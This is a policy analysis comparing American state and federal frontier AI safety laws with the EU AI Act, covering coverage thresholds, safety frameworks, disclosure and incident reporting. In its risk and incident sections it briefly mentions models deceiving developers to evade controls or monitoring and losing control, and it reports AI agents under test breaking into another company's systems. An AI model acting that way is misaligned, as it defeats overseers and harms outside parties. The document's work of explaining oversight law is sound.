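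The governor signed the bill on 19 December, and the agreed replacement became law the following March (New York State Senate, 2026). The replacement drops the ban on dangerous deployment, so the statute no longer has a separate rule forbidding release when a company judges a serious risk acceptable. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

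The replacement also changed which companies have the heavier duties. The June bill applied them to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, while the final text, like California's, applies them to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that spends $150 million on training and earns $20 million a year would have been a large developer under the June bill but is not one under the final text. Maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the earlier amounts. The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The theft of model weights now has to result in death or bodily injury to count, whereas the June bill required only that it demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm.

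Legislators strengthened Hochul's proposal in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only have reason to believe that one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas her draft asked how they approach them. The law also creates an office with rule-making powers, funded by the developers. Some provisions go further than the June bill. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from at least 100 in the June bill.

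Gounardes told City & State New York that the final law was the strongest in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Berman and Oberfield saw no substantive advance on California's law. The sponsors have a good case on incident reporting and supervision. But on whether a developer may release a dangerous model, the final New York law is much closer to California's than to the bill the legislature had passed.

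Both sides lobbied over the act. The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), claims that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken the act. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed its alignment with California because this made expectations clearer for companies operating in several states. On the safety advocates' side, a lobbying firm claimed a share of the credit on behalf of its client, Secure AI Project, in the Monday Morning Memo.

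### How Illinois came to require audits

MultiState had expected safety advocates to push for audits after California and New York passed laws without them. Illinois lawmakers took up the idea in 2026. Their bill, SB 315, reused the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, and added a yearly independent audit. Legislators could therefore focus on one major new duty instead of arguing again about which models to cover and what a framework should contain.

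Illinois lawmakers then amended the audit provisions to address concerns raised by Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, according to the Daily Herald. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect a company's proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. That task is more definite than the one in SB 1047, under which auditors would also have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

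OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News. In late May, the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July with Anthropic representatives present. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes state Representative Daniel Didech, a sponsor, who compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel and said that government had built safeguards in response to each. The case for the law also included a recent example, Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had described as too powerful a cyberweapon to release publicly.

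The companies' support, the ready-made template, the one-year delay to the audits and growing concern about new models could all have helped, but this record does not show which mattered most. A state legislature passed audit requirements almost unanimously within a year of their removal from New York's bill, so they cannot have been politically impossible.

### Did lawmakers learn, or did lobbying work?

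The table compares the two broader bills with the laws that followed. It lists RAISE twice, as the legislature first passed it and as it stands now.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Required shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
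| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the model's training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation |

One explanation is that lawmakers learned which duties were workable. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company told legislators in 2024 that applying its own framework to a first product launch had revealed many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months drafting it. If a developer could not write clear rules for itself, a legislature was unlikely to do better, so it was reasonable to require companies to write frameworks and be honest about them. The Illinois amendments, which dealt with practical questions about auditors and confidential information, also look like the result of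 learning.

However, this explanation does not fit everything lawmakers removed. California's own experts recommended audits, but the state passed a law without them. Anthropic had argued that a 72-hour reporting deadline would do more harm than good, but New York and Illinois both adopted one, and the company supported the Illinois law anyway. When lawmakers dropped audits and quick reports, no state had yet tried either on frontier developers, so neither had failed in practice.

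The signs of industry influence are clearest in New York. Governor Hochul began with the text of a law that developers had already helped to soften, and the final agreement cut the penalties by 90% and removed the ban on dangerous releases. This does not prove that lobbying caused each change. Similar rules in two large states do make compliance easier, and Hochul cited a lack of specificity, though that does not justify cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The lower fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

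Companies in the industry wanted different things. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic proposed little enforcement before a catastrophe in return for clearer liability after one. The laws that followed gave developers most of the flexibility Anthropic had asked for without the additional liability it had proposed in exchange. New York's act does not direct courts to weigh the quality of a developer's framework when they decide who should pay for a disaster. It also creates no private right to sue and preserves the developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. Existing negligence law still applies.

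The ban on dangerous releases is harder to judge. Nobody can calculate the probability that a new model will help cause a catastrophe, so experts could disagree about whether a risk was unreasonable, and a developer might not know in advance whether a release was legal. But courts regularly apply reasonableness standards to unfamiliar products, and SB 1047 had listed factors for them to consider. Developers also make this judgement whenever they decide that a model is safe enough to release. No state has enforced such a ban on frontier developers, so there is no practical evidence that it would fail.

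Europe offers a partial comparison. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe how they manage them, and most of the leading American developers signed the Code that explains how to comply. That makes it harder to argue that a binding duty to reduce risk is unworkable in itself, though it is not evidence that the European approach makes models safer.

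## Which developers, models and dangers do the laws cover?

The EU's rules for the most capable models start at 10^25 training operations, while those in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26 and reserve heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would keep the 10^26 threshold but rank companies by revenue and AI spending together. The American texts define danger by casualties, property damage and a short list of causes, while the EU's definition has no figures and includes harm to public health and fundamental rights.

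### The EU presumption and the power to designate

Under the AI Act, only general-purpose models can present systemic risk. The Act sets no compute threshold for general-purpose models, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions, such as a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

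The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notice may therefore be due before training ends.

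The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the leading ones. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of complying with the rules, not as grounds for exemption. As the best models improve, a new model trained with just over 10^25 operations has a stronger case for exemption than it would have had in 2024.

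The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles, lists criteria including the number of users, the quality and size of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model that cost little to train could therefore qualify if it had a very large number of users. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

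### Compute, revenue and spending in the American texts

The 10^26 figure matches the one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models of that size, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer in all three states, whatever its revenue. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company has to count that company's revenue. New York's act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains.

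The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets three tiers of developers. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would be a frontier developer. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would also need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds would be more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The spending total includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Companies in a higher tier would also have the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

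The sponsors' discussion draft of June 2026 applied the $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, so a company with almost no sales would have been exempt from even the basic duties. The July bill applies that test only to large developers. Its definition of an affiliate may contain a drafting error. The states count companies that a developer controls "directly or indirectly", but the U.S. House bill refers to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

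### Three invented companies

Suppose three companies sell their models in the EU and operate in all three states. The revenue figures below are for the last calendar year, and the spending figures are for the last 36 months. Revenue in earlier years was lower.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 5 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |
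| Revenue | $2 billion | $300 million | $20 billion |
| AI development spending | Not relevant | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed |
| **California** (in force) | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| **New York and Illinois** (from 1 January 2027) | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
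| **FRONTIER Act** (bill, July text) | Not covered | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |

Company A earns almost seven times as much as Company B, but none of the American texts covers Company A, because they apply a revenue test only once a model has passed the compute threshold. The EU rules have no revenue test and cover all three companies.

The main difference between the state laws and the federal bill is that the states classify developers by revenue, while the FRONTIER Act would classify them by AI spending. Company B is a well-funded start-up that spends far more than it earns, so it has the lighter duties in the states but would have most of the heavier ones under the bill. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would instead be large in the states but not under the bill.

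A company that spent $3 billion on a frontier model and sold nothing would be an ordinary frontier developer under all four American texts, unless it had an affiliate with high revenue. That is hard to justify if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because a model can be stolen or escape control whether or not it has customers. Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork than to how dangerous its model is.

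The measurement periods matter for companies that grow quickly. If a start-up's revenue jumps from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer under the state laws until 1 January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would check their figures on the first day of every month, so the start-up could change tier during 2027.

### What counts as a catastrophic or systemic risk

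These definitions determine which dangers a developer has to look for. California's law and the Illinois bill define catastrophic risk in the same words, and New York's definition follows California's. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to harm on the scale shown in the table, through one of the listed causes. California's law does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material."

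| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Same | Significant impact on the EU market; no figures |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help that is not publicly available with any of these weapons or a cyber weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
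| Cyberattacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Same, plus help with a cyber weapon | Cyber offence |
| Other crimes | A model acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it | Same | Not a separate category |
| Loss of control | A model evades its developer or user | Same | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Harmful manipulation |
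| Anything else | No | No | Other systemic risks that the developer identifies |

All the American texts exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not legally create a catastrophic risk. The second is risk from lawful activity by the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The FRONTIER Act also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

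The FRONTIER Act would fill a gap in the state laws by adding cyber weapons to the dangers covered. Suppose criminals direct a model to write malicious software, then use it to shut down several ports and cause $2 billion in damage. The state definitions cover cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so they probably exclude this attack, which people planned and supervised. The FRONTIER Act would cover the model's help in developing the weapon if that help was not publicly available. The gap is especially awkward for Illinois, because fear of a model's hacking ability was part of the case for its law.

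The July bill's phrase "single incident", which was not in the sponsors' June draft, also excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model's bad medical advice injures hundreds of people one at a time over a year, no single incident reaches the threshold, and bad advice is not among the listed causes either.

The EU might treat the same problem as a systemic risk. The definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, covers actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It also covers a significant impact on the EU market due to a model's reach. The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", as when one flaw in a model passes into thousands of products. It must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, so advice that even a weak model could give might not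 qualify.

The Code is more specific. Signatories must always assess four named risks, and CSET explains that they must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The American definitions are easier to apply, and a developer can argue about them in court with some precision. But they are precise because they leave dangers out, and a developer could satisfy all of them without considering mass manipulation.

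### Is training compute a good measure?

The EU, the three states and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models to cover. For some common types of language model, the Commission recommends a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, or model weights, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU threshold. The same model would need about 83 trillion training tokens to pass the American threshold.

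The European Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now. It also accepts compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, which is below the American threshold. In four years it would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold as well. A fixed threshold would still cover the leading companies if they keep training larger models. That works if the law's purpose is to monitor the most advanced models, but it works less well for a danger like help with a biological weapon, which is just as serious when the model took less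 compute to train.

Governments can also revise the thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. Illinois's emergency management agency will make recommendations starting in 2029.

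Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce official can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Allowing increases is sensible because a fixed compute threshold gradually covers more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper. But if a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the official could not bring it under the rules without a new act of Congress.

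Developers now improve models considerably after the original training run, so a compute threshold that counted only that run would be easy to avoid. All the texts therefore include later training by the developer, and the Commission expects companies to keep counting throughout a model's life. The Commission also counts compute used to generate private training data. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100. It need not count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or data that anyone can download.

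The American definitions do not mention generated data. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations under the Commission's method, but it could argue that it remained below the American threshold.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25 operations. The American texts set no such fraction. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a start-up does not become one by lightly fine-tuning a large open model. But the model's compute total includes the original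 training run, so this reading is open to argument.

Even an accurate count of training compute does not reflect how much more a model can do if it later gets better tools or more time to work on a problem. The EU can respond by designating the model. According to European Commission guidance on AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive in that choice.

In distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The Commission does not count the large model's training towards the small model's total. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the small one took 4 × 10^24 plus 10^24 to generate private training data, the small model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold.

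As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to an article on JD Supra. The amended act, like California's, uses only the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that trains a large model above that threshold and distills it into a smaller one below it is still a frontier developer because of the large model, but the smaller one is not a frontier model. If a different company does the distilling, the California and New York laws may not cover that company.

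The EU has two possible ways to cover a small distilled model. It can designate the model. The duties for the original model might also extend to a developer's own distilled version, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The Commission took this broad view partly because distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but the guidelines do not settle how far this view extends to distilled models.

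**Internal models.** The American texts cover unreleased models more fully than the EU's AI Act does, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, even if it never releases the model. The AI Act regulates providers that place models on the EU market, and it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Commission expects developers to manage risks from the start of the main training run, but a model that a company never releases may fall outside the EU rules. Even in the United States, a company without much revenue would have only the lighter duties.

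If a law instead covered models based on tests of their abilities, a developer would not know whether it applied until the model had been trained, and the results would depend on who ran the tests and how hard they tried. California's reviewers must consider how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold largely meets the first two criteria, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's records to verify how much compute it used.

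A compute threshold therefore makes sense as a first filter, provided that someone can add the dangerous models it misses. The Commission can add them, and it can supplement the threshold with benchmarks. It has also begun to look at measures other than ability, such as a model's reach, the subject of a study published by its research service (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*). This leaves smaller developers with less certainty, because they cannot rule out designation just by staying below 10^25. The definitions in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give companies that certainty, but they offer no way to add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

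## What must developers publish or file about their safety practices?

California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York will impose nearly identical duties from 1 January 2027. The EU requires more documents, but developers send most of the safety material to the AI Office rather than publishing it. EU law also requires developers to reduce the risks they describe, whereas the state laws mostly let companies decide whether to do so.

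### The safety framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The most important are the capability thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result. The developer must also explain how it reviews these assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it uses outside evaluators. The other subjects are security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, outside standards, updates to the framework, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

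Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps people without scientific training plan how to produce a dangerous virus. Its framework could set the threshold at a doubling of their success rate. But SB 53 doesn't require figures, so the framework could instead refer to a "significant" improvement. That wording would be harder to defend in New York, where the framework must be detailed and the Department of Financial Services could issue rules on the point.

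All three states require developers to review their frameworks every year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but it can act on the change before publishing. It could relax a threshold, release a model that would have exceeded the old threshold, and publish the new framework three weeks later. The transparency report for that model might reveal the change sooner.

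The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has a slightly shorter list. It has no separate item for applying safeguards or for managing risk from internal use, although developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. The bill makes up for this by having the Commerce official set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

The EU Code requires more specific content. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a signatory to define tiers of systemic risk, justify its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and none of the American texts requires one. The framework must also state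 when in a model's life the company will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of training compute, and whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to proceed.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | In use by signatories |
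| Regular review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| After a material change | New text and reasons published within 30 days | Same | Same | Reasons published within 30 days | Changelog; AI Office gets access within five business days |
| Main reader | Public | Public | Public | Public | AI Office |
| Must the developer follow it? | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Yes, under the Code |

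The regular EU review must cover the company's conduct as well as its framework. The signatory must identify and explain any departures from the framework, and make a plan if more are possible. A signatory that ignores its framework breaks a voluntary code rather than a statute, but it also weakens its evidence that it complies with the AI Act.

### Documents that accompany a new model

Under the state laws, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the company's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took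 under their frameworks. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without publishing any safety results.

The transparency report can be part of a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with their models, so it may add little to their work. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare. The 2028 start date applies to the framework and the audit but not to the transparency report, so the report appears to be due from 1 January 2027.

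The FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay publishing its report if it first supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, perhaps to a military customer. The developer would still have to send the report to the Commerce official by the time of that deployment. The state laws allow redactions but have no such exception.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market, explaining how they identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office therefore sees the analysis behind the company's decision to release the model, whereas Californians get a summary of the company's assessments. Under the Code, signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary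 to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Developers of general-purpose models also have to keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training process, computing power and energy use, even if their models are too small to count as a systemic risk. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information to help them understand what it can and cannot do. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can use the Code's Model Documentation Form for both, and that they commit to keeping the information up to date, accurate and secure.

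The public summary of training data describes the content used to train the model, partly so that copyright holders can find out whether a developer may have used their work. A safety researcher may learn something from it about what the model is likely to know, but it contains no test results. California has a similar requirement in a law separate from SB 53. According to CalMatters, developers of generative AI must post documentation about their training data before they make a system available to Californians.

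### Periodic filings on internal use

Since a transparency report is due only on deployment, it may come months after a company's own engineers start using a model. California fills part of this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company with no new assessment apparently has nothing to send, and how often it does assessments depends largely on its own framework.

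A developer in California can also choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office in writing. In New York and Illinois, and under the FRONTIER Act, the agency would have to agree to the schedule.

These filings are confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and limits access to officials with a specific need to know. The Office's yearly public report will cover safety incidents but not the internal-use summaries. The public can read in a company's framework how it intends to manage internal use, but will not learn from the filings what the company found. New York's office may pass its summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53's sharing provision mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

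The EU Code requires signatories to assess risks continuously, including during development, and to consider the models they use as well as those they sell, but it has no equivalent quarterly filing.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has signed the whole Code, but has never trained a model above either threshold. On Monday 4 January 2027, it approves a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Training starts on 1 February, the company's engineers begin using the model on 3 May, and customers in California and the EU get access on 13 September.

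| Document | Rules | Latest date | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | 18 January 2027 | European Commission |
| Safety framework | California | 1 February | Public |
| Safety and security framework | EU Code | Finished by 15 February, available by 22 February | AI Office |
| Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | California | About 3 August, then every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
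| Model report | EU Code | Before release on 13 September | AI Office |
| Technical documentation | EU AI Act | 13 September | AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model get their own version |
| Summary of training data | EU AI Act | 13 September | Public |
| Training-data documentation | California, separate law | Before release on 13 September | Public |
| Transparency report | California | 13 September | Public |
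| Review of the framework | California | 1 February 2028 | Public, if the company changes the framework |
| Assessment of the framework | EU Code | 13 September 2028 | Company; the AI Office sees any resulting update |

The California framework is due on the first day of training because SB 53 gives new large frontier developers no grace period. The FRONTIER Act would allow them 90 days. In the EU, a signatory must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In this example, the four-week deadline comes first.

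The August date is approximate because SB 53 doesn't say when the first three-month period begins.

Californians can thus read the company's thresholds more than seven months before release, but they may not see how the model performed against them until customers have the model. The AI Office learns of the model much earlier and gets the model report before release. But the company could send the report the day before release, and the Code doesn't require it to wait for the Office's approval.

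### Redactions and false statements

Under the state laws, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction is meant to protect, and keep the full text for five years. It does not have to send the full text to the state when it publishes the redacted version.

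The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce official, but it would also allow redactions to protect the company's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Almost everything in a safety framework describes a way of preventing risk, so a company could try to use this ground to remove the most informative parts. In the EU, signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what the Office receives.

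The state laws also forbid every frontier developer they cover, even one with little revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Neither the New York State Senate text nor California's limits these bans to official documents, so a misleading statement in an interview or a sales presentation could violate them.

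A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive relies on a competent internal review to say that nobody outside the security team can copy the model's weights, and the review later turns out to be wrong. The statement is probably lawful, but it would not be if the executive had already seen a log of engineers copying the weights.

The federal bill is much narrower. It would prohibit only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, so this provision would not cover a false claim in the framework or to a newspaper.

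### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The American state laws require a large developer to define its own risk thresholds, publish them and follow its framework, without setting a maximum level of risk. In the EU, signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. But Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, so following a weak framework is not enough.

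Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The signatory's framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art", which lets the AI Office compare it with the best current practice.

Suppose a company's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can guide a novice through every step of making a nerve agent. Tests show the company's new model can help with nine out of ten steps. In California, the company could publish the threshold and a truthful summary of the result, apply whatever safeguards its framework calls for, and release the model without breaching SB 53. In the EU, every signatory must assess chemical weapons risks, and the company would have to justify its criterion. The AI Office could argue that the criterion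 is too lax and that the company has failed in its duty to reduce the risk. It might lose, because the Act does not define an acceptable level of risk either.

The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. Its minimum requirements could limit how weak a framework may be. For the largest developers, it would also add a general test, applied by licensed private assessors, of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

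### Is disclosure enough?

Requiring disclosure spares legislators the technical choices needed for a detailed safety standard. Transparency can also advance accountability, competition and public trust, according to the State of California findings. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Disclosure is also easier to administer than a duty to reduce risk. A small agency can check that a framework covers all ten subjects, but it needs specialists to judge whether a company's tests for biological risk are good enough. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total to implement the AI Act. They had drafted the chapter assuming that about 5 to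 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the Office cannot assess the reports properly, it will struggle to enforce the duty to reduce risk.

But disclosure works only if a reader can act on what a company discloses. Customers can switch to another developer and investors can sell their shares, but the victims of a biological attack may have no dealings with the company. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to reject a framework whose safeguards are too weak.

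Making companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to give only 20 employees access to the model weights breaks the law if it gives access to a 21st, so it may prefer vague commitments like those SaferAI's researchers criticised in voluntary frameworks. New York reduces this problem by requiring detail, but companies still choose how strict their commitments are.

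Publishing safety documents could reduce a developer's liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both documents could therefore avoid liability for harm it caused through carelessness.

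The objections to disclosure are strongest where a company sets a lax threshold and nobody can make it change. But under the EU's approach, outsiders cannot judge how well the AI Office reviews documents they are not allowed to read. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to publish their frameworks, giving a regulator the unredacted versions and letting it set minimum standards. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest, although its minimum standards would depend on rules that nobody has yet written.

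## What must be reported when something goes wrong, and how soon?

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But all three states define these incidents narrowly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that state law did not require a report. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required one within 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice may have required one within five days, depending on how EU law treats unreleased models.

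### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
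- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Only its deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt, and by then it may be too late to stop the thieves from using the model.

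The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury condition for both stolen weights and loss of control, but deception would still have to demonstrate increased catastrophic risk to be reportable.

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death counts however the model caused it, whereas in the three states it counts only if it results from tampering with the weights, theft of the weights or a loss of control.

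| | California | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Bill | Act in force; Code in use by signatories |
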